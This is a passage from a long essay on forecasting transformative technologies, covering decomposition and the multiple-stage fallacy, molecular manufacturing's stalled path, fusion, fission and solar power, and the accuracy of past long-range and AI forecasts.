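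niplav then tested the method on GPT-4, using 100 forecasting questions that had been settled after the model's training data ended. When the model listed conditions and multiplied their conditional probabilities, its average logarithmic score was −0.206, compared with −0.439 when it answered directly. (A score of 0 is perfect.) niplav had been 75 percent confident of the opposite result. However, the direct prompt told the model to give a number and nothing else, so the difference may come from having room to reason at all. niplav suspects this too, and thinks that splitting does push estimates towards zero but also makes the forecaster think harder. The result is also about an old model, so it says little about people or current systems.

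Allyn-Feuer and Sanders defend their 0.4 percent estimate partly by pointing out that they get 41 percent for 2100 using the same list of steps, except the one about faster learning. The method therefore doesn't force the answer to be tiny, which is a fair reply to the claim that multiplying so many steps is a trick. But this doesn't show that 0.4 percent is right, because they chose the probabilities behind both estimates.

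They also used conditional probabilities, some of which were lower than the unconditional ones. They think governments are more likely to regulate AI, and rival states more likely to start a war, if AGI seems close. Success at one step can therefore make a later step harder, which Silver's example might lead a forecaster to forget.

The weakest part of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's argument is its treatment of AI speeding up research, which could make several steps more likely at once by helping people find better algorithms, design cheaper chips and build better robots. They thought a rapid acceleration unlikely, mainly because steam engines, electricity and computer chips had each helped to produce more of themselves without causing one. METR's assessment of Anthropic in October 2026 found that using AI in research probably accounted for most of a recent acceleration in capability there. That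 estimate is very uncertain and covers only one company, but it is a good reason to raise several of the 2043 figures together.

Carlsmith, in a discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, accepts that his estimate raises questions about multiple-stage fallacies, but says that estimating a claim without breaking it into parts can hide how many things have to be true at once. The conjunction fallacy shows that people often overlook this.

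### When there are several routes

An intellect that greatly exceeds human performance is more likely to arrive because there are several paths to it, according to a 2020 blog summary of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom considers AI the most likely path. The others in the book include copying a human brain in software and improving human intelligence biologically.

He is right that a second path helps, unless it takes money or people away from a better one. How much it helps depends on what it has in common with the first. The table adds a second five-step path to the worked example, with the same odds and average times.

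| Second path | At least one path complete by 2100 |
|---|---|
| None | 18% |
| Succeeds or fails together with the first | 18% |
| Shares the first four steps but has its own last step | 24% |
| Shares only the first step | 31% |
| Entirely independent | 33% |

The last row is one minus the chance that both paths fail, or 1 − 0.82 × 0.82. It matches the 33 percent for one path with no deadline only by coincidence. A path that people try only after another fails adds less to the total probability, because it starts late. If work on an independent second path begins in 2060, that path has only about a 5 percent chance of being complete by 2100, and the chance that at least one of the two is complete by then is 22 percent.

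People can also exaggerate the value of extra routes, which is the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse. Suppose someone lists ten routes to a technology and gives each a 20 percent chance of success. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 89 percent. But suppose every route needs the same ingredient, such as much cheaper energy, and the 20 percent comes from a 40 percent chance of getting that ingredient and a 50 percent chance that the route then works. The chance that at least one succeeds then can't exceed 40 percent, however many routes are listed.

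| Number of routes, each with a 20% chance | If independent | If all need the same ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 49% | 35% |
| 5 | 67% | 39% |
| 10 | 89% | 40% |

Advocates rarely write this calculation down. They more often say that a technology could arrive in many ways, and leave the listener to conclude that it almost certainly will.

Dividing time into years can have the same effect. Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagines someone estimating the chance that humanity survives superintelligent AI in each of the next hundred years. Knowing nothing in particular about a year such as 2093, this person says 99 percent for every year, which implies a 63 percent chance of disaster within the century. Someone who gives a new technology a 1 percent chance of arriving each year because it sounds cautious is making the same mistake. The resulting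 52 percent chance by 2100 may be right, but reluctance to go as low as 0.1 percent a year isn't a good reason to believe it.

Bostrom's argument also gives no reason to raise a forecast that already includes every route. Davidson's priors, for example, are probabilities that AGI arrives by any method. If a forecaster starts from them and then raises her estimate because AI researchers have several promising methods, she is counting those methods twice, unless there are more of them than she would have expected.

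### Checking a decomposition

The forecaster should write down a direct estimate for the whole path before listing any steps, because she will find it hard to ignore the product once she has seen it. Suppose her direct estimate for the five-step path is 30 percent by 2100, and the product comes to 18 percent. She could close the gap by raising every step from 80 to 89 percent, or nearly close it by cutting the average time per step from 15 years to 10. If she finds neither change believable, she should lower her direct estimate. If either change seems right on its own, the product was too low.

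Next she can regroup the steps by estimating the second, third and fourth as a single step. Her figures imply a 51 percent chance that all three are achievable once the first is done, so she should check whether her new estimate is also about half. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders suggest a shortcut for steps that almost always succeed or fail together: keep the least likely one and set the others to 100 percent. If two of the five steps are like this, the chance of eventual success rises from 33 to 41 percent.

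It also helps to ask what would have to happen for the technology still not to exist in 2100. Carlsmith did something similar in an appendix he added to his report, which restates his argument with fewer premises and in both positive and negative forms. Someone who has listed five things that must go right may find that she has been assuming by default that the technology won't arrive, when that would require every company and government working on it to fail or stop.

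Shared causes need the most care because they affect both the steps and the routes. The forecaster should list anything that could change several of her numbers at once, such as a long war, a worldwide ban, much cheaper computing or AI that speeds up research. For each important cause, she can calculate the completion probability with and without it, then average the two results, weighted by how likely the cause is. The earlier example did this with easy and hard fields, which raised the estimate for 2100 from 18 to 24 percent. Accounting for a possible ban would usually lower the estimate. It would also make a second route less useful, since a government that bans one route will probably ban the other.

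The same check applies to evidence. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) describes a forecasting system that starts from a prior and multiplies its odds by a likelihood ratio for each relevant factor. This leaves a record that readers can examine, but the result is correct only if the factors are independent given the outcome. Suppose the prior is 20 percent and two news reports each have a likelihood ratio of 3. If the reports are independent, the probability rises to 69 percent. If both reporters spoke to the same engineer and the second learned nothing new, the probability should rise only to 43 percent.

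## Visible paths that were completed, stalled or never seen

Molecular manufacturing is a good historical test of these methods because Eric Drexler proposed the idea and described a path to it in 1981, and nobody has yet built the machine that path was meant to produce. He and his supporters have since published designs, performance figures and dates, so a forecaster can check which of their claims held up. Fusion, fission and solar power followed quite different courses.

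### What exploratory engineering can establish

Drexler's theoretical applied science, which he also calls exploratory engineering, studies what machines the known laws of physics would allow if somebody had the tools to make them. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) quotes him explaining that it resembles the first phase of ordinary design but serves a different purpose. Ordinary engineers sketch a machine in order to build it, whereas exploratory engineers want to find a lower bound on what future technology could achieve, so they can leave wide safety margins and don't need the best design.

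Drexler's model is the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who in 1903 used this equation to study space travel:

gain in speed = exhaust speed × ln(mass with fuel / mass without fuel)

A rocket needs about 9.5 kilometres a second of speed to reach orbit, allowing for losses to gravity and air, and burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.5 kilometres a second. The rocket must therefore weigh roughly eight times as much with fuel as without it, which is difficult but physically possible. Tsiolkovsky had no idea how to build the engines, tanks or guidance systems, according to a review on the website Fourmilab. The first satellite reached orbit 54 years after he published his equation, and nobody could have used the equation to predict how long that would take.

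In *My Critique Of Drexler*, the economist Robin Hanson (2013) thinks Drexler is right about what physics allows in molecular manufacturing, but finds no argument in Drexler's work for why the technology should come soon or suddenly. Drexler describes his subject as the timeless implications of physical law, not the consequences of human action.

A theoretical design might still make a technology arrive sooner. MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* argues that people knew the principle of the electrical relay in the 1820s but built relay computers much later because they lacked a theory of computation. If a missing theory is holding a technology back, exploratory engineering can remove that obstacle. But Tsiolkovsky already had the theory, and the engineering still took half a century.

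### The design and the proposed paths

Chemists usually mix ingredients and let the molecules collide at random. In *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler proposed machines that would hold reactive molecules and press them together at chosen points, a process called mechanosynthesis. Open Philanthropy's list of the book's claims includes positioning to about 0.1 nanometres, roughly the width of a hydrogen atom, and assembling a one-kilogram object in less than 10,000 seconds, or under three hours. A production system could also double its stock of equipment in that time. With enough energy and raw material, it could grow about 400-fold in a day.

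Drexler made a similar calculation in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015). If molecules sit one nanometre apart on a conveyor moving at 10 centimetres a second, 100 million pass a given point every second. He cut that to one million operations a second to allow for everything else the factory has to do. A factory about a metre across could then make the parts for a copy of itself in about 1,000 seconds, given enough power and cooling. The hundredfold allowance covers errors in the speed, but not the possibility that the reactions don't work at all.

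Researchers have proposed several ways to reach such a factory. *Molecular engineering* (Drexler, 1981) starts with proteins. Once chemists could design proteins, they could make molecular machines that position reactive groups precisely, then use those machines to build better ones. DNA is another possible starting material because researchers can choose sequences that fold themselves into a planned shape. By 2015, Drexler imagined a device made from such biological molecules that would work like a 3D printer in liquid. Successive versions would use stiffer materials and less liquid until they became dry factories.

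The other route uses scanning probe microscopes, whose fine tips can move single atoms. In 1990, IBM researchers used one to spell the company's initials in xenon atoms. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, was more enthusiastic about this route than Drexler and the physicist Richard Jones, who thought biological materials were more promising.

### Smalley's objections

Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued between 2001 and 2003 that molecular assemblers could never work. Several atoms take part in a chemical reaction at once, so a machine would need several "fingers" to control them, and fingers made of atoms would be too fat to fit. They would also be too sticky, since an atom bonded to a finger might not come off in the right place.

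Drexler replied that his machines would guide reactive molecules, much as enzymes do, and would not need such fingers. He also complained that Smalley had attacked a "universal assembler" capable of making anything. Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation* denies that assemblers could build everything that could exist, but it also claims that they could build almost anything the laws of nature allow, so Smalley's reading was understandable.

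Living cells prove that molecular machinery is possible, but not that the rigid, dry kind Drexler proposes would work. Jones points out that biological machines are floppy, work in water and depend on the random jostling of molecules. Drexler's preferred path has to get from machines like these to rigid, dry ones, and he told Open Philanthropy that he had not written extensively about how to do without the liquid.

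### What happened when researchers tried

The Nanofactory Collaboration, which Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle started in the early 2000s, wanted to build a desktop factory that would turn simple fuels such as natural gas into products with a diamond-like structure. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a computational physicist's 2023 investigation, describes the plan's four stages in order: placing atoms on diamond, building complex structures under computer control, running many such operations in parallel, and building the factory. The group expected to finish the first three stages by 2023 and to have commercial factories by 2030.

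Simulations tested a tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. Lowering the tool was easy, because the pair released energy as it bonded to the surface. Lifting the tool without the pair was harder, because pulling the pair off the surface took less energy than detaching it from the tool. Placement failed in four out of five simulations with a germanium tip and in all of them with a silicon tip. Two tools would also fuse if they touched.

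This closely resembles Smalley's "sticky fingers" problem, but it doesn't confirm that the problem is insoluble. The result depended on the material, and the group later reported that the germanium tool succeeded every time in a more advanced simulation. The 2023 investigator finds that hard to believe, because the system would always have to end in the higher-energy state.

Moriarty's team in Nottingham was the only experimental team to join the project. It abandoned diamond after ten months, largely because the surface is extremely hard to image and the researchers could not have told whether they had placed an atom correctly. They then moved to silicon and made a tiny mechanical switch that they could flip with a probe tip. The investigator found hardly any publications on diamond mechanosynthesis after 2013.

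### The 2015 review and the missed dates

Open Philanthropy reviewed molecular manufacturing in 2015 and found no scientific consensus on whether it was feasible even in principle. The US National Academy of Sciences had published the most careful earlier assessment in 2006. The Academy identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations but did not trust them to predict the speeds, error rates or efficiency that a real system could reach, and it recommended funding experiments.

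The Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing*, an account by supporters, goes further and says nobody has suggested any flaws in Drexler's analysis. That claim is too strong, because Moriarty and others have published detailed technical objections. The Academy also spent only four pages on the subject, so its failure to name a flaw is weak evidence that there are none.

The people Open Philanthropy interviewed disagreed about timing. Drexler and Chris Phoenix, who ran research at an organisation that promotes the technology, thought a version powerful enough to change society might be possible within ten years, given substantial funding and agreement on a path. Moriarty, Jones and the scientist Adam Marblestone thought it was further off. The review relied on conversations with these five people, and its author had once worked with Drexler. Its conclusions are so cautious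 that the small number of interviews and the tie to Drexler probably mattered little.

Ten years have now passed, but Drexler and Phoenix's forecast has not been tested. It was conditional on the money and the agreement, and nobody supplied either. Drexler had also said that he did not expect such factories within the decade.

Drexler's forecasts from 1995 look much worse. *A Double Feature on The Extropians* introduces a retrospective on the best estimates of seven members of the Extropians, an online group of technology enthusiasts. Critics who cite the retrospective say Drexler did worst of the seven. By their account, he expected that by 2026 there would be working assemblers, revival of people frozen after death, minds copied into computers and a substantial part of the economy outside the solar system. None of this has happened. The critics may have garbled the last prediction, which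 is extreme given that light takes over four years to reach the nearest star.

These misses are correlated. Nick Szabo, another of the seven, had noted in *Theoretical Applied Science* that hopes for nanotechnology and for reviving frozen people naturally go together. Someone who wrongly expects assemblers by 2026 will probably get the other dates wrong too, so the forecaster should count the misses as closer to one large error than four. Drexler's defenders add that if everything arrives in the next thirty years, he will have been wrong by only a factor of two. An error of that size would be forgivable for a question about 2100, but the defence assumes that the technology will arrive. Drexler has also been right about other things. In 1986, for example, he expected a worldwide hypertext system within about ten years.

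As of 2026, no one has built a molecular factory. Researchers can make complicated shapes from DNA and proteins, and very small structures with every atom in place, but nothing large. The protein route has advanced furthest. In 2003 David Baker's group made a protein with a shape unknown in nature, and in 2024 he shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein design. A comment under *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* mentions at least two private companies pursuing mechanosynthesis.

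The two available guesses about the remaining time, each one person's intuition, include dates both before and after the end of the century. The investigation estimates that success, if it comes at all, will take at least 60 years at the 2023 rate of research, which means 2083 or later. Hanson guessed that the field had covered 10 to 30 percent of the distance in 27 years and had one to three centuries to go. At a steady pace, his percentages imply 63 to 243 more years, or 2076 at the earliest.

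### Infeasible, difficult or unfunded

Supporters and critics can both explain why the factory doesn't exist. The design may be infeasible, the path may be harder than its designers thought, or nobody may have paid for the work. Until someone makes a serious attempt, there would be no factory in any of these cases, so the delay alone does little to show which explanation is right.

An actual attempt would be more informative. Suppose a government paid for a ten-year programme to place a hundred carbon atoms at chosen points on a surface. The percentages in the first two columns are invented for illustration.

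| Explanation | Credence before | Chance the programme succeeds | Credence after success | Credence after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The factory is infeasible | 20% | 5% | 2.5% | 32% |
| The path is harder than thought | 50% | 30% | 37.5% | 58% |
| Nobody paid | 30% | 80% | 60% | 10% |

Failure would nearly rule out lack of money as the main explanation, but it would barely distinguish an infeasible design from a difficult one. To tell those apart, the forecaster has to look at how the attempts fail. The design is probably just difficult if a new material or a better microscope removes each obstacle, but it is probably infeasible if the same obstacle appears with every material and physicists can trace it to a general law.

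There is good evidence that the field was underfunded. Open Philanthropy found no focused research effort anywhere, although the American government's nanotechnology programme had a budget of more than $1.5 billion for 2015. Jones estimated that $150 million over ten years, or about 1 percent of that budget each year, would significantly enlarge the field. But officials and scientists spent the available money on other projects, partly because they doubted that this one would work. Drexler blames the slow progress on the lack of agreement about feasibility, while Jones mainly blames the difficulty of the science.

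The evidence for difficulty is stronger. The Nottingham team met a serious obstacle within ten months of starting. Protein design was well supported because of its uses in medicine, yet getting from Drexler's paper to Baker's new protein took 22 years, and that was only the beginning of the path. The best explanation is probably that the path was hard and looked too hard to fund, though there is still a real possibility that it is infeasible.

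AI could shorten the delay by helping with design and simulation. According to the 2023 investigation, this probably would not help enough, because researchers still have to prepare samples, maintain equipment and work out why an experiment failed. AI systems have become much better at research since then, but those physical steps remain.

### Fusion: a long trend without a power plant

Fusion researchers have an excellent measure of progress, the triple product, which multiplies the density of the hot fuel by its temperature and by how long it holds its heat. The best machines raised it roughly 10,000-fold between the late 1960s and the late 1990s, doubling it about every two and a quarter years. In 1997 the JET machine in England produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from 24 megawatts of heating. Then progress on this measure nearly stopped, partly because the next step required a much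 larger machine, ITER, which is being built in France. Its builders now expect full fusion experiments to begin in 2039, and ITER will not generate electricity.

In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light. The lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid, so the fusion energy was about 1 percent of the electricity used. The facility has since raised its yield to 8.6 megajoules. Private fusion companies have attracted billions of dollars, and one, Helion, agreed in 2023 to supply Microsoft with fusion electricity from 2028. At the end of 2026 there is still no commercial fusion plant.

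The triple product was a good guide to whether fusion would work, but not to whether it would be profitable, because a commercial power plant also needs walls that survive years of radiation, a way to make its own tritium fuel, and a competitive price. In 1976 American planners expected that the smallest budget they proposed would never produce a power plant, and actual spending later fell below that level.

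### Fission: a chain reaction without a trend

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". He was right about the methods he knew, which consumed far more energy than they released. Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and soon thought of a chain reaction, in which each neutron that splits a nucleus releases more neutrons. But he knew of no element that would behave this way until chemists in Berlin discovered the fission of uranium in December 1938.

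Physicists could then measure *k*, the average number of new neutrons from each fission that go on to cause another. Over *n* generations, the number of neutrons is multiplied by *k*^n, so the reaction grows if *k* is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Enrico Fermi's experiments in New York gave a *k* of about 0.87 in 1941. At that value, 1,000 neutrons dwindle to one within 50 generations. On 2 December 1942, in Chicago, he achieved a self-sustaining reaction with a *k* of 1.0006.

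Nine years had passed since Rutherford's speech and less than four since the discovery of fission. There was no useful trend to extrapolate in the first five of those nine years, and wartime secrecy hid the very good trend of the last two from outsiders. Open Philanthropy's interviewees thought molecular manufacturing was extremely unlikely to surprise a close observer unless a government developed it in a similarly secret project.

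People often cite Rutherford's mistake against sceptics such as Smalley. It shows that an eminent scientist can be wrong about what is possible, but a forecaster needs to know how often such scientists are wrong when they dismiss a technology as impossible, and people rarely quote the correct dismissals.

### Solar power: a trend with customers

Bell Laboratories demonstrated a practical silicon solar cell in 1954. Adjusted for inflation, the price of solar modules fell from over $100 a watt in 1976 to less than 40 cents in 2019. Solar power supplied about 7 percent of the world's electricity in 2024. It is now widely used, but it has not yet brought a transformation on the scale of the industrial revolution.

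Solar cells had customers long before they could compete with coal. In the 1950s, satellite builders needed them at almost any price. Owners of remote buildings and telephone equipment bought them next, and later households did with government subsidies. Each group paid for production that helped make the next generation cheaper. Molecular manufacturing has no similar series of early customers. Drexler expected the first biomolecular printers to matter less than ordinary synthetic biology, so they would have few buyers.

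| Technology | Trend visible beforehand | Who paid before it was competitive | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular manufacturing | None for the whole path | Almost nobody | No factory |
| Fusion power | Triple product up about 10,000-fold | Governments, then private investors | No commercial plant |
| Nuclear fission | None before 1939 | Governments at war | In use since the 1940s |
| Solar power | Price down more than 99 percent | Space agencies, remote users, subsidised households | In wide use |

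Solar power and fission succeeded, while fusion and the molecular factory were delayed. A visible trend does not explain the difference, since solar power and fusion both had one and fission did not. Funding distinguishes them better, but fusion stalled despite receiving billions. The trend in solar power was in its price, which also determined how many people bought it. Fission had no such price to track, but once physicists had discovered it, they knew that each fission had to cause more than one further fission on average. Fusion researchers will still have several separate problems to solve after the plasma works, and the builders of a molecular factory have not shown that they can reliably take the first step.

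The two successes among these four technologies don't establish a base rate of 50 percent, because the four were chosen for being famous and for having turned out differently. Even in a random sample, two successes in four would be statistically consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 93 percent. The two delayed technologies could also still arrive. If both do so by 2100, all four will count as successes for a forecast about this century.

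## How accurate long-range forecasts have been

Four famous technologies are too few to show how often forecasters are right. Larger collections exist, including lists of predictions published more than thirty years before their deadlines. Muehlhauser (2019) examined several of these collections for Open Philanthropy in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* and reported that he learned little from them about the accuracy of forecasts of ten years or more.

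### Why old forecasts are hard to score

Many old forecasts are too vague to check. One from 1964 was that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". It is unclear whether the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 counts, since it could do little else. Other forecasts are precise enough. One from 1980 was that the world's population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, so the forecast overstated the growth by roughly a tenth.

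Forecasters also rarely stated how confident they were, so nobody can check their calibration. Anyone can build an excellent record by making easy predictions, such as that the world's population will stay above five billion. To account for difficulty, a scorer needs a baseline, such as what a simple extrapolation or a poll of educated people would have predicted at the time, but hardly any of the old studies recorded one.

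Muehlhauser adds that the forecasters often had little reason to try hard. As far as he could tell, nobody connected with the best-known studies later checked the results.

Open Philanthropy commissioned a study of long-range forecasts, completed in 2018, but its analysts treated every prediction as a claim about when something would first happen. Under that approach, the population forecast was off by two or three years, rather than 4 percent too high. In his post, Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the study.

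### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had eight experts rate each prediction on a five-point scale. He counted a prediction as accurate if its average rating was at least "a good prediction of innovation that has materialized".

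Judges rated about 45 percent of the forecasts as successful. They gave the highest ratings to cheap worldwide communication, business computing, satellite broadcasts to homes and the many uses of lasers, and the lowest to human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives and inexpensive missile defence.

*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) compares this result with Kahn and Wiener's confidence. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates, which could mean only that they thought most of the innovations had good odds. But they also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, which they gave even odds "give or take a factor of five", or 17 to 83 percent. Each item on the main list should therefore have had a probability above 83 percent. For comparison, untrained people who say they are 90 percent sure of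 an answer to a fairly hard general knowledge question are right 70 to 80 percent of the time.

There are reasons to judge these predictions leniently. Kahn and Wiener also wrote that they were not trying to predict "any particular aspect of the future". Some items, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit", could mean almost anything. Nobody recorded what other experts expected in 1967, so we cannot tell whether 45 percent was a good score. The finding of overconfidence is more reliable because it does not depend on that comparison. Even if the judges had wrongly marked 20 of the 100 predictions as incorrect, only 65 percent would have been correct.

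Albright found that about 80 percent of the predictions about computers and communication were correct, compared with half or fewer in each of the other eight fields. He asks whether steady trends such as Moore's law made computing easier to predict. If they did, forecasters can be somewhat more confident about technologies that depend mainly on cheap computing than about medicine or transport. But many of the correct computing predictions would then have succeeded for the same reason, which makes them weaker evidence of foresight.

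### A thousand technology forecasts

A larger project for the US Department of Defense also found that forecasts about computers were more accurate than others. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the project's analysts checked 310 forecasts in a first round. In 2012 they extended the work, extracting 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, and could check 1,055 of them.

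Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested nine attributes of forecasts that might affect their accuracy. Only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference. Forecasts were more accurate when they used quantitative rather than qualitative methods and when they had shorter time horizons. Methods that relied on experts produced the most predictions that eventually came true, but quantitative methods were better at predicting when events would happen.

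The experts may simply have predicted safer things, and nobody can tell without a measure of how hard each prediction was. If they didn't, the result would be encouraging for anyone who relies on experts for a question about 2100, since the exact date matters less over such a long period.

New Space Economy reports that the forecasts as a whole did better than uninformed guesses. Long-range forecasts were apparently an exception. In *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney quotes Fye and colleagues' conclusion that these had "a worse success rate than a random guess". That result depends on what counts as a random guess, since a year picked at random from the next ten is more likely to be close to the right one than a year picked from the next hundred. Muehlhauser finds the project's model of random guessing unconvincing, so the comparison deserves little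 weight in either direction.

Fye and colleagues also found that forecasters overestimated the wait for an event about as often as they underestimated it, so just adding a few years to each old prediction wouldn't correct them. But an event that still hasn't happened has no date to compare with the forecast, which makes it hard to measure the worst cases of optimism, such as Drexler's 1995 dates for assemblers.

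### Three science fiction writers

Karnofsky was more favourable in a 2022 post, *The track record of futurists seems … fine*. He chose the three most famous science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and asked the research firm Arb to collect and score the predictions they had made outside their fiction. Choosing them for their fame reduced the risk of picking writers because their predictions had succeeded or failed.

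Arb could clearly mark 389 predictions as right or wrong, and 44 percent of them were right. Clarke scored 47 percent, Asimov 44 percent and Heinlein 32 percent.

These scores are evidence against the claim that futurists are nearly always wrong. But there is no baseline, and the writers seldom gave probabilities, so 44 percent could reflect foresight about surprising events or poor judgement about fairly predictable ones. Kahn and Wiener scored almost the same, but their result looks much worse because they had said how confident they were.

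Scores also depend on who does the scoring. In *Futurist predictions*, Luu assessed a different group and gave the physicist Michio Kaku a score of 3 percent. He found the futurist John Naisbitt's predictions too vague to score. The inventor Ray Kurzweil marked his own predictions and called 78 percent of them entirely correct. The gap between Kaku's and Kurzweil's scores probably reflects differences in marking as well as in foresight.

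### New nuclear powers and changing borders

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems by asking precise questions and collecting probabilities. His 2005 book on expert political judgement dealt mostly with forecasts of one to five years. Accuracy declined towards chance but was still clearly above it, as both Muehlhauser and Tarsney point out. People often wrongly cite the book as proof that experts do no better than chance after five years.

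Tetlock had also asked a few questions about the next 25 years, and the last of these came due in 2022. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. In 1988 and 1997, participants estimated the chance that each of about twenty countries or groups would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also estimated the chance that particular borders would change or regions would break away.

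The researchers used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A 90 percent forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, while always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. The table compares the participants with a rule that gives every case the average rate of change.

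| Question | Cases that changed | Average-rate rule | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

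The average-rate rule is a demanding baseline because it uses the true rates, which nobody knew in advance. The nuclear specialists still had half the rule's error at 25 years. They had given an average probability of 72 percent to the countries that became declared nuclear powers within that time and 9 percent to those that did not. The border specialists also beat the rule, but they did no better than people from other fields.

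Scores get worse over longer periods partly because more cases change, so comparison with the rule is a better guide to skill than the score alone. The nuclear specialists cut the rule's error by about two thirds at 10 years and by half at 25. On borders, participants cut it by about a third at 5 and 10 years but only by about an eighth at 25. Skill lasted much longer on nuclear weapons than on borders, which Tetlock and colleagues suggest may be because the engineering of a bomb is better understood than the politics of secession.

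The evidence is thin, as the researchers admit. Thirteen people took part in 1988, including 4 nuclear specialists, and 34 took part in 1997, including 11 specialists. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, so the specialists' success depends on three countries. Participants spent about a minute on each country and had to round to the nearest 10 percent, and as a result 65 percent of all answers were zero. The researchers had also chosen things that change slowly, to give forecasters a chance of being right.

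One of their questions was more like forecasting a transformative technology, because it concerned an event that had not happened in the previous half-century. In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave an 11 percent chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years, while the others gave 18 percent. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better, but a single outcome is very weak evidence that their probability was more accurate. For the next 100 years the two groups gave 40 and 42 percent, so trusting the specialists more would barely have changed the forecast.

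The participants also tended to underestimate how risk accumulates. Those who gave an event at least a 10 percent chance in the first five years usually raised their estimates too little for the longer periods. A steady risk of 10 percent every five years comes to 79 percent over 75 years, so this mistake could easily make a forecast for 2100 much too low.

Evidence from shorter forecasts is mixed on how fast accuracy declines. In unpublished data from Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project, which Open Philanthropy reproduced, ordinary forecasters did about as well as chance a year before a question closed. The superforecasters, who had the best records in the project, did much better and were roughly as accurate a year ahead as four months ahead.

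Ordinary forecasters' accuracy may decline over longer horizons partly because a question about whether something will happen by a certain date gets easier as the date approaches, when much of the period has already passed. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, found that Open Philanthropy's forecasts about its own grants were no less accurate over longer horizons. But staff chose those questions themselves, and the longer-range ones may have been easier.

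### Were AI researchers always wrong?

In their 1955 proposal, the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop wrote that a carefully selected group could make "a significant advance" on one or more of the problems they listed. They are often said to have made the bolder prediction that they would solve human-level AI in one summer. That account is usually the first example given by the many people who believe that AI researchers have promised human-level machines in every decade since the 1950s.

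Some leading researchers made very bad forecasts in the 1950s and 1960s. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1967 Marvin Minsky predicted that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be largely solved within a generation.

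Other forecasters were more careful. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine" before 2000. He was wrong, but one miss at a little over even odds doesn't show that he was poorly calibrated. In 1972 Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, surveyed 67 computer scientists. Almost all expected human-level machines to take at least 20 years, and many said 50 or more.

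This first wave of optimism ended around 1973, when the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a scathing review of the field for Britain's Science Research Council and funding fell. For a long time afterwards, few researchers publicly forecast human-level AI within a decade or two. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly in expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from specialists. Many of the companies that hoped to sell them failed, but most had not promised a machine that could do everything a person can. Japan's Fifth Generation project came closer to promising this, with plans for computers that could reason and hold a conversation.

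The number of failed waves affects how sceptical a forecaster should be of the present one. Laplace's rule, with each wave treated as a trial, gives the current wave a 1 in 3 chance of being right after one failure and a 1 in 7 chance after five. The rule is far too crude for a final estimate, but someone who counts every AI boom as a failed prediction of AGI will start out much more sceptical than the history justifies.

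### Recent forecasts of AI progress

Since 2022, forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. That year the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters and subject experts estimated the probabilities of various catastrophes this century and of many nearer-term events. In 2025 it checked the questions whose outcomes were known and found the two groups about equally accurate overall.

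The superforecasters and the experts both underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 percent. Systems from two companies did so in July 2025. Participants overestimated how fast some climate technologies would progress, so they did not underestimate technology in general.

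In 2026 the institute found that its standing panel of AI experts had made the same error. The median expert had forecast a best score of 14 percent on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, but the best score reached 33 percent.

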